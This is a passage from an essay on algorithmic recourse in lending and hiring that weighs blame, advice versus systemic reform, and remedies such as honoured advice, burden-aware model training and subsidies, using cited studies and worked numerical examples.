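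Interviews about automated decisions and their explanations, reported in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), give some support to the worry about applicants. Some participants readily endorsed a refusal when they could see something reasonable that the applicant might have done differently. One thought it fair to refuse a man a £5,000 loan because, according to the explanation, he would have succeeded with £2,000 more income or a smaller request. Another said that a driver with many accidents deserved to be denied cheap insurance, unless the accidents were pure bad luck.

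The participant who commented on the loan took the alternatives as a sign that the lender had behaved well. Nothing in his comment suggests that he asked whether the applicant could earn another £2,000. But finding a refusal fair is different from blaming the applicant for it, and we can't judge from a few remarks how common either reaction is.

Advice can also affect how refused people see the decision. *The Role of Initial Acceptance Attitudes Toward AI Decisions in Algorithmic Recourse*, by Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima and listed among NTT's conference papers (NTT, 2025), reports an experiment on car loans with 534 participants. Those who initially rejected the AI's decision found the advice less reasonable and less actionable, and later viewed the decision more negatively. Attitudes could improve when people thought the advice explained the criteria or offered a realistic plan. So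 advice may make a refusal easier to accept, which is good if the refusal was justified and worrying if it wasn't. However, the experiment measured acceptance, and people can accept a decision without blaming themselves for it.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could describe the same refused applicant to several groups and vary whether the lender gives no explanation, the main reason, advice the applicant can follow, or advice the applicant can't follow. They could then tell every group that the applicant still hasn't qualified a year later, and ask separately who caused this, who is to blame, who should act and who should pay. The critics would be right to worry if people blamed the applicant as much after impossible advice as after advice the applicant could follow, but would have less reason to worry if people blamed the lender for the impossible advice.

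### Advice without accusation

Defenders of recourse can point out that people can give advice without blaming the person who receives it, as a doctor does when showing someone with asthma how to use an inhaler. Most people understand the difference between advice and blame, and a bank could write that its refusal is not a judgement of the applicant's character.

But what advice implies depends on who gives it and what they leave out. If the inhaler instructions came from the owner of a factory whose smoke was causing the asthma, and didn't mention the smoke, residents could fairly complain even if every instruction was correct and polite. A lender is in the doctor's position when it refuses a loan because the applicant can't afford the repayments, and its advice about debt is then straightforward help. But if the main reason is a questionable rule of its own, the lender is in the factory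 owner's position, and the same advice draws attention away from the rule.

The wording of some advice also implies a judgement. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh give the example of a recommendation to cut "non-essential" spending, which might include church donations or family gatherings. A bank may be right that the money would pay off a debt, but calling the spending "non-essential" implies that it went on things that don't matter.

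A related defence is that someone can have a task without being at fault. After a car accident that someone else caused, only the injured person can do the physiotherapy. Young relies on the same idea when she asks people who have done nothing wrong to help change unjust structures. On this view, giving an applicant a flipset assigns them a task without implying that they are to blame.

Giving someone a task can lead to blame later. In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that if people have a responsibility to act and don't, then after enough time they are at fault for that failure. Lima and colleagues likewise note that neglecting a responsibility for the future can make someone responsible for what then happens. So a letter that gives an applicant a task without blaming anyone may later become grounds for blaming the applicant if the task isn't done. Whether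 that blame is fair depends on whether the applicant could do the task and whether it was reasonable to give it to them.

Physiotherapy passes both tests if the patient is well enough to do it, but we would still normally expect the driver who caused the accident to pay for it. A recourse letter usually leaves the applicant with both the whole task and the whole cost. A lender that wanted to assign a task without implying fault could offer to share the cost, or at least say what it will do itself, such as keeping its offer open for a year.

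### Applicants who are at fault

Sometimes the person refused is responsible, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh agree. Someone who borrowed money with no intention of repaying it has little reason to complain when a bank asks for a better record, and a driver with a string of speeding fines should expect to pay more for insurance. Always blaming institutions would be as careless as always blaming applicants, because it would treat people's choices as if they made no difference.

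Recourse software can't tell applicants who are at fault for a poor record from those who aren't. Suppose two applicants have each missed six loan payments, one because she gambled the money away and the other because she was in hospital. Their files are the same, so they get the same advice to make every payment on time for the next two years. The advice may be right for both, because both need a better record. But it isn't evidence of who was at fault, and an observer who infers fault from it will be wrong about the woman who was in hospital.

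Past fault also doesn't settle how much a person should have to do now. The gambler may deserve criticism, and the lender may be justified in refusing her. But if she has to work 70 hours a week for three years to get an ordinary bank account, the burden is out of proportion to anything she did. Scanlon's distinction between blame and what people owe each other also applies to her.

### Keeping advice from people who want it

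Advice may make refused people feel guilty, but most would probably hate it if an institution withheld advice to protect them. In the survey *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022), rejected applicants strongly wanted explanations, which might help them find a job sooner or get a better-paid one. When the researchers asked how much they would pay for an ideal explanation, some were disgusted by the question because they thought employers owed them one for free. It would be paternalistic to keep useful information from these people because it might upset them.

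Critics of recourse can accept all of this, because a lender can give plain reasons without detailed instructions and let applicants work out what to do. Sohini Upadhyay and colleagues tested this approach in 2025. In one of their examples, a bank tells someone to earn $10,000 more, unaware that childcare prevents them from taking extra shifts. The same person might be able to use less of their credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card, but the bank doesn't tell them that this could help.

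*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, describes experiments in which participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been turned down for an internship. They chose courses for the students to take before reapplying, and tried to keep the number of terms low. Some saw a rejection letter with specific changes to make, and others saw only a list of the features that had counted most against the student. The software that produced the letters had no information about when the college offered each course.

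Letters that recommended one set of changes and letters that only listed reasons led to about the same rate of success on reapplication. When the timetable clashed with the recommended changes, participants given reasons alone got their students accepted sooner. Recommending two sets of changes raised the success rate above that for reasons alone, but the students still got in later when the timetable clashed. Participants nevertheless liked reasons alone the least.

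The participants were counsellors planning for imaginary students, not people facing a year of overtime after a real refusal, and the researchers did not measure blame. But the results weaken the claim that a lender must prescribe specific changes to be helpful, and give lenders a reason not to rely only on what people say they prefer. The lender could tell the 65-year-old that age was the main reason for the refusal, list debt and income as other factors, and offer specific targets if asked. The applicant could then decide whether to pay off the debt, try another bank or call a lawyer.

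## Better personal remedies or changes to the system

A lender could give better advice to the applicant with 15 spare hours a week and $300 a month, or it could change the rule behind the refusal. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano expect many readers to object that work on recourse distracts from deeper problems. People need recourse so badly because their lives are precarious, and they would have much less to reverse if they couldn't lose a job or home over one refusal. Recourse also gives people one more thing to attend to, when a change to the system might help them without any effort from them.

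They reply that academics can work on precarity and recourse together, or "walk and chew gum at the same time". They also argue that recourse already exists, because wealthy and well-connected people routinely get decisions reversed. On this view, the proposal is to distribute recourse better.

### Whether advice weakens support for reform

Whether people can pursue both better personal remedies and changes to the system depends on how attention and political support work. Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, doubt that the two combine as easily as many people hope. They are behavioural scientists who had mostly studied ways of improving individual choices, and they now think this emphasis was a mistake. They use "i-frame" for policies that help individuals do better under existing rules and "s-frame" for policies that change the rules. A flipset is an i-frame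 remedy because it takes the lender's model as given and looks for something the applicant can do.

Chater and Loewenstein give several reasons to expect i-frame policies to weaken support for s-frame ones. People find it hard to hold two views of a problem at once. They also tend to treat responsibility as a fixed total, so the more they assign to individuals, the less they assign to the system. And they may worry less about a problem once they have done one thing about it. For example, US farmers who had adapted their own practices to climate change were less supportive of government climate policy. The two also point out that companies opposed to regulation have promoted individual solutions for decades.

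The most direct evidence they cite comes from experiments Loewenstein helped run. The experiments involved a carbon tax and a "nudge" that would enrol households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. Some respondents could choose only whether to have the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Later experiments varied which policy people considered first, and added a similar pair of retirement policies, a savings nudge and higher social security taxes.

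| Respondents | Policy | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| General public, costs of the tax stressed | Carbon tax | 45% | 26% |
| General public, order varied | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| General public, order varied | Social security expansion | 59% | 41% |
| Public policy graduates, order varied | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
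| Public policy graduates, order varied | Social security expansion | 64% | 54% |

The last of these drops was too small to rule out chance, and the drop was only about 8 points when the researchers repeated the first experiment with 800 people. But the pattern doesn't seem to come from a dislike of adopting two policies at once. When they paired the carbon tax with the retirement nudge, which is unrelated to the climate, support for the tax stayed at 44 per cent.

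In a further experiment, support for the tax was 70 per cent when people considered the tax first and 60 per cent when they considered the nudge first. When the researchers also explained how little the nudge would reduce emissions, support for the tax was 72 per cent, and the nudge remained about as popular as before. The nudge seems to have weakened support for the tax by giving people false hope of a cheap solution.

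Other studies suggest the same. In Japan, households randomly assigned to report their own energy saving became less supportive of a carbon tax. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues propose in *Costly Distractions* that individual and systemic approaches compete for limited attention, even though they are complementary in principle. In their experiments, people who had just seen a list of individual solutions then suggested more individual solutions, and assigned more responsibility to individuals than to governments. However, a meta-analysis that Chater and Loewenstein cite found that people's own green behaviour had only a small negative effect on their support for policy.

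The main published challenge is *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025). In its first experiment, 303 people in Iran and 308 students in Australia rated ten climate policies. Some saw eight individual policies and two systemic ones, some saw the reverse, and some saw five of each. A second experiment made the contrast stronger by showing about 625 members of the Australian public only individual policies or only systemic ones, all about energy. The mix made no significant difference in either experiment to support for systemic policies or to how much responsibility people assigned to the government.

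Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that the design of *Costly Distractions* may explain part of the difference. Participants had to invent policies before they answered the questions about responsibility, and may have copied the kind of policy they had just read about. This criticism doesn't apply to the carbon tax experiments, which had no such task. Ghasemi and colleagues list several other studies that found no crowding out, but one of their own results is consistent with it. Australians who said they came across more individual solutions in daily life were slightly less supportive of climate policy. That is only a correlation, and the same people were less inclined to think that individual solutions could replace systemic ones.

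The two sets of results may be compatible. In the carbon tax experiments, people decided whether to adopt a costly policy when they were also offered a painless one for the same problem. In Iran and Australia, people rated how effective each policy on a list would be, and nobody presented one as a way of avoiding another. Crowding out is therefore probably most likely when someone offers the personal remedy as a substitute and people overestimate what it can do.

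None of these experiments was about recourse, and an applicant reading a refusal letter is in a different position from a voter considering a tax. The closest parallel would be a lending association telling a regulator not to restrict the use of a feature, because every refused applicant now gets advice. The regulator might well accept this if it believed that most applicants could follow the advice. That belief warrants caution. Chater and Loewenstein cite an analysis of 126 trials by two large US nudge units, covering 23 million people, in which the average effect was 1.4 per cent, against 8.7 per cent for nudges in academic journals. Hardly any trials have tested recourse advice outside simulations and imaginary refusals.

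Individual remedies are also easier to test than changes to the system. A bank could send different refusal letters to randomly chosen applicants and soon know which worked better, but it would be much harder to apply a different credit law to randomly chosen people. Chater and Loewenstein worry that if policymakers treat randomised trials as the standard for good evidence, they will favour the policies that are easiest to randomise.

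Chater and Loewenstein agree that personal remedies and changes to the system can be combined, as when governments put gruesome labels on cigarette packets and also tax and restrict smoking. So it is still fair to reply that people can do both, as long as whoever promotes recourse says how many people it can't help and doesn't offer it as a reason to leave the rule alone.

### Sharing out what the well-connected have

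Some recourse already exists, so people would not all be equally helpless without flipsets. But the recourse of the well-connected is very different from a flipset. Someone who pays a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket hands the work to another person, and someone who gets a job through a friend bypasses the usual procedure. Neither has to spend a year changing their income or education. If a bank sends poor applicants a list of changes while rich ones telephone a director, everyone has recourse in some sense, but the rich still have an easier kind.

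Sharing the advantages of the well-connected fairly would mean giving everyone a capable representative, or having officials who can make exceptions for people without contacts. Some of these advantages can't be shared. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point out that a job obtained by calling in favours would otherwise have gone to someone else, so it is fairer to stop the favours in that case.

### Making personal recourse less onerous

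Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose several changes that keep recourse but reduce its burden. One is the cost ceiling described earlier, above which the lender says the route is probably too onerous. This saves some people a wasted year, though it doesn't get them the loan. Someone can also count how often applicants reach the ceiling, an idea Venkatasubramanian and Alfano credit to an anonymous reviewer. A high number or proportion would suggest that the problem lies in society and needs structural reform.

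Publishing the count would also reduce crowding out, for the same reason that explaining the nudge's small effect restored support for the carbon tax. A regulator who knows that 400 of a bank's 1,000 refused applicants have no reasonable route is less likely to see advice as a solution.

But the bank shouldn't set the ceiling by itself. Suppose the cheapest route costs more than $600 a month in time and money for 400 applicants, but more than $900 for only 150. A bank that wants to publish a small number can choose the higher ceiling without helping anyone. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want panels of experts and affected people to decide which features count as actionable, and such a panel could also set the ceiling.

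Even then, the count would miss people who can't make all the changes together, although the total cost is below the ceiling. The bank would need to publish a separate figure for people who have no attainable route at any cost. A high count could mean that the bank's rule is too strict or that local wages are too low, and these problems would need different remedies.

Representatives, or "fiduciaries", could take over some of the work. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano imagine a hospital patient on a morphine drip who can concentrate for only a few hours a day. The insurer has refused to pay for treatment because it was "non-routine", and the bills could bankrupt the patient. They think family and friends must be able to act for the patient. Without that assurance, someone might reasonably refuse treatment for fear that they couldn't deal with the insurer while recovering. A representative could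 be a relative, someone with power of attorney, or someone a court appoints.

This works well for the hospital patient because the task is an appeal, and a relative can make phone calls and send documents. It works less well for recourse in the narrow sense, because nobody else can earn the loan applicant's certificate or work their shifts. A representative could find a cheaper course, negotiate a later deadline and handle the new application, which would save some hours but probably not seven a week.

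Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also suggest that software could measure the burden on the representative instead of the applicant. That makes sense for a lawyer who can finish in one hour a task that would take the applicant ten. But if the applicant's sister looks after the children for seven hours a week, she gives up 364 hours a year. A calculation that left out her hours would show a lighter burden even though the family was doing just as much work. Unless somebody pays representatives, people whose relatives have the skill and time to help will benefit most.

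The lender can also promise to honour its advice. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano take two models from criminal law. In the United States, a new law can't disadvantage someone for what they did before it existed. Under a similar rule for recourse, advice would stay valid either forever or until a stated date, and anyone who met its terms in time would get the benefit even if the rule had since changed. Under the European principle of *lex mitior*, or "milder law", people get whichever rule is more lenient. If a university advises a student to reach a grade average of 3.3 and the requirement later rises to 3.5, the student still needs only 3.3, or only 3.1 if the requirement falls to that. Where neither rule is clearly milder, the student may choose.

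In *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, Boxer and Neill (2025) propose that legislators require either stable models or endorsed advice. If the law endorses a recommendation, following it is enough for a favorable decision, whatever the current model would predict about the applicant. Such a promise moves the risk of a rule change from the applicant to the institution. Independent coaches and consultants can't make this promise, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano say such advisers should clearly warn that the rules may change.

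Institutions would probably respond to the risk of having to honour their advice. A bank that must honour its advice for two years may ask for more than it now requires, in case defaults rise, or may stop giving advice if the law lets it. A college with 20 places can't promise one to each of 100 applicants. It could guarantee places to a few and tell the rest their chances, but it would have to choose who gets a guarantee.

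### Training the model to leave people a route

The remedies so far leave the lender's model as it is. Boxer and Neill change the model, so that more of the people it refuses have a route to acceptance and the routes cost less. They give everyone a burden between 0 and 1. It is 0 for a person the model accepts and 1 for a person it refuses who has no recourse. For anyone else:

burden = (e^(cost / λ) − 1) ÷ (e^(cost / λ) + 1)

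The number λ sets how quickly the burden rises with cost, and the researchers use 0.1. With this value, a cost of 0.1 gives a burden of about 0.46, and a cost of 0.2 gives about 0.76. Because having no route counts as the worst outcome, a model can't score well just by offering low-cost routes to a few people.

The researchers then train the model to minimise both its errors and people's burdens. The training also penalises any extra burden that a person carries because of their sex or race, which the researchers estimate with a causal model. It penalises differences between groups in that extra burden as well. Accepting people who will default also lowers the total burden, because accepted people carry none, so the researchers add a further penalty for accepting unqualified people.

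They compared the result with models trained only to avoid errors. The figures below are for a small neural network, averaged over 50 runs. "Error" is the average of the share of unqualified people accepted and the share of qualified people refused.

| Data | Training | Refused people with a route | Average cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mortgages | Errors only | 65.3% | 0.089 | 0.514 |
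| Simulated mortgages | Errors and burden | 99.9% | 0.058 | 0.511 |
| German credit | Errors only | 97.5% | 0.083 | 0.408 |
| German credit | Errors and burden | 99.3% | 0.055 | 0.429 |
| Law school grades | Errors only | 76.6% | 0.194 | 0.414 |
| Law school grades | Errors and burden | 100% | 0.119 | 0.450 |

Routes took less effort on all three datasets, and on two of them far more people had a route. The tradeoff was somewhat higher error on the German and law school data, although Boxer and Neill report no statistically significant loss of performance.

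These models had little accuracy to lose, so the results don't establish that recourse can generally be provided with almost no loss of accuracy. By this measure, the mortgage models were no better than a coin toss, which would have an error of 0.5, and the others were only moderately better. A bank with a much more accurate model might lose more accuracy by providing recourse.

The costs in the table also measure how much features change, not the hours or dollars needed to change them, so the loan applicant could be counted as needing only low-cost changes and still be unable to make them.

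Even so, this approach rightly gives the initial work to the model's designers. Boxer and Neill say that designers share the responsibility for people's results because they choose the model. Retraining takes the designers' time and the bank's money. Applicants still have to make changes, but smaller ones, and they don't have to fill in a form to have the changes reduced.

### Explaining the decision first

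Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would have refusal letters put explanation before advice. On their "understanding-first" view, an institution owes people an account of the main reasons for its decision. Someone who understands a decision can answer questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, and can tell the central causes from the marginal ones. For example, understanding why a ripe apple falls requires knowing about the weakening stem and the Earth's gravity. The moon also pulls on the apple, but a person who knew only that would understand very little.

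This leads Sullivan and Kasirzadeh to accept explanations that recourse researchers reject, such as that a younger applicant would have got the loan. An explanation could also include facts about institutions, such as that a bank was free to judge people by their type of job when it could have used fairer criteria. To stop companies from picking whichever explanation suits them, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want designers to register their assumptions and methods in advance and keep to them.

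They admit they have no method for producing such explanations. They suggest looking for features that matter across many applicants, or for the accepted profiles closest to the applicant's own, but say counterfactuals may be the wrong method. The institutional facts are even harder to provide because they don't appear in an applicant's file.

An explanation alone could also disadvantage people who were able to act. The other loan applicant has the same file but has 25 hours a week and $600 a month to spare. A letter with only the reason "your income is too low for your debts" would be true, and might be the best account of the refusal, but it would leave out that a certificate, extra shifts and faster repayment would together be enough. This applicant might work on income alone, gain 5 of the 11 points, and be refused again. Some people would work out the other changes themselves, as the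 participants who planned courses for imaginary students often did, but that takes time and some skill.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh avoid most of this drawback by allowing the bank to send advice as well. They add that an explanation helps people plan even if nobody can act on the reasons it gives, because people can stop pursuing what is closed to them. An explanation gives the applicant with 15 hours no extra time or money, but it might help them challenge the rule, alone or with others the bank refused for the same reason. A list of personal changes gives them much less to challenge.

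### Lowering the requirement

If the bank required 10 points instead of 11, the applicant with 15 hours and $300 could qualify by working the extra shifts and making the debt repayment. They would still have to do both, so a lower requirement reduces the burden without removing it.

Whether the bank should do this depends on how often people with 10 points default. Suppose it earns $1,200 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default. It breaks even when one borrower in six defaults. If 15 of every 100 borrowers with 10 points default, the bank makes 85 × $1,200 − 15 × $6,000 = $12,000, so it was turning away profitable business under its old requirement. If 20 default, it loses $24,000, or $240 a loan.

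A government could cover that loss if it thought wider access to credit was worth $240 a loan. But the 20 people who default are also harmed, because they end up with a debt they can't pay and a worse credit record, while the other 80 have the loan they needed. A lower requirement is therefore easiest to defend where the old one was needlessly strict, and hardest where it stopped people from taking loans that were likely to ruin them.

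Sometimes the fault is in a feature rather than the pass mark. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish features that affect a decision from features that ought to. They mention a tool for screening job applicants that favoured people named Jared and people who had played lacrosse at school. Changing their name might be an applicant's easiest flipset, but the employer ought to fix the tool. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want regular audits of the gap between what a model measures and what it is supposed to measure, perhaps by the same panels that decide what is actionable. If the certificate in the loan example turned out to have no bearing on whether people repay, the bank should stop awarding points for it and set a new pass mark for the remaining features.

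### Supplying the missing hours and money

If the bank has good reason to require 11 points, the applicant needs to make all three changes. Together, they take 7 more hours a week and $150 more a month than the applicant has, so somebody else would have to supply the missing time and money.

| What changes | Best the applicant can then do | Points | Enough for the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shifts and repayment | 10 | No |
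| Bank requires 10 points | Shifts and repayment | 10 | Yes |
| Someone supplies $150 a month | Shifts and repayment | 10 | No |
| Someone supplies 7 hours a week | Shifts and repayment | 10 | No |
| Someone supplies both | All three changes | 14 | Yes |

Help can fail in the same way as advice. Suppose a charity gives the applicant $150 a month and a nursery frees 7 hours a week. Each solves a real problem, but neither gets the applicant any closer to the loan unless the other helps too. If each organisation evaluates only its own programme, both may conclude that this kind of help doesn't work.

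Supplying both the money and the time would cost $7,260 over a year if childcare costs $15 an hour. The money is $1,800 of that, and freeing 7 hours a week is the other $5,460. The total is about 30 times the $240 that would cover the bank's average loss in the worse of the two cases above. But the applicant who gets this help ends the year with a certificate and a smaller debt, which are useful whatever the bank decides and may make default less likely.

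There may be a cheaper solution if the applicant can take the course first and make the other two changes afterwards. The bank would then only need to explain the right order and honour its advice for a full year. Such a promise can sometimes replace thousands of dollars of support, but only when the changes don't have to be made at the same time.

Public interventions can also help people before any bank refuses them. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, by Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues, suggests that some unfairness in recourse may come from social conditions, and that changing those conditions may address it better than constraining the lender's model. Cheap public childcare, for instance, would give more free hours to the loan applicant and to parents who never apply for a loan. Taxpayers, most of whom had no part in the refusal, would pay for it, whereas a bank that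 changes its own rule bears much of the cost itself.

### When a subsidy leaves people worse off

A subsidy can harm the people who receive it, as Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan showed in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019). In their model, people pay to improve how they look to a decision-maker without becoming better qualified, and one group pays more than the other for the same improvement. In some cases, subsidising the disadvantaged group makes both groups worse off and benefits only the decision-maker.

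Suppose, for example, that a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true score is at least 70, but people can buy extra points, and a loan is worth $1,000 to each of them. A point costs $100 in group A and $200 in group B, so members of A will buy up to ten and members of B up to five. To avoid losing any good borrower from group B, the bank sets its pass mark at 75. It then also accepts people from group A with true scores as low as 65.

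Now the bank pays part of group B's costs, so each point costs them $125. They will buy up to eight points, and the bank can raise its pass mark to 78 without losing any good borrower from group B.

| Applicant | Pays before the subsidy | Pays after the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Group B, true score 72 | 3 × $200 = $600 | 6 × $125 = $750 |
| Group B, true score 76 | $0 | 2 × $125 = $250 |
| Group A, true score 72 | 3 × $100 = $300 | 6 × $100 = $600 |
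| Group A, true score 66 | 9 × $100 = $900 | Not worth buying, so refused |

Nobody in the table gains from the subsidy, not even the people who receive it, but the bank does if the subsidy costs it less than the bad loans it now avoids.

The result depends on the bank raising its pass mark, and on points that have nothing to do with repayment. Paying off a debt is different, because it leaves a person better able to repay the next loan, a benefit they keep even if the pass mark rises. So the warning applies most strongly to subsidies for test coaching, application consultants and other spending that mainly improves appearances. A government that subsidises applicants could also protect them by requiring the bank to honour its existing advice, so that the pass mark can't rise for people who are following it.

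A different problem with aid for people short of money or time is that applicants may exaggerate how short they are. Checking bank statements and work schedules would mean more paperwork for the people with the least time. Paying providers directly for childcare or courses reduces the temptation to exaggerate, since a free nursery place is useless to someone without young children. But people who could have paid for themselves can still take the places.

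Offering the help to everyone removes the reason to exaggerate but costs more. Suppose a bank refuses 100 parents, 30 of whom need the full $7,260 of support. Helping only those 30 costs $217,800, while helping all 100 costs $726,000. If the government can identify the 30 cheaply and without intrusive questions, it should probably target the aid. Otherwise, lowering the requirement by a point may be the better use of public money, even if the government has to cover some of the loans that fail.
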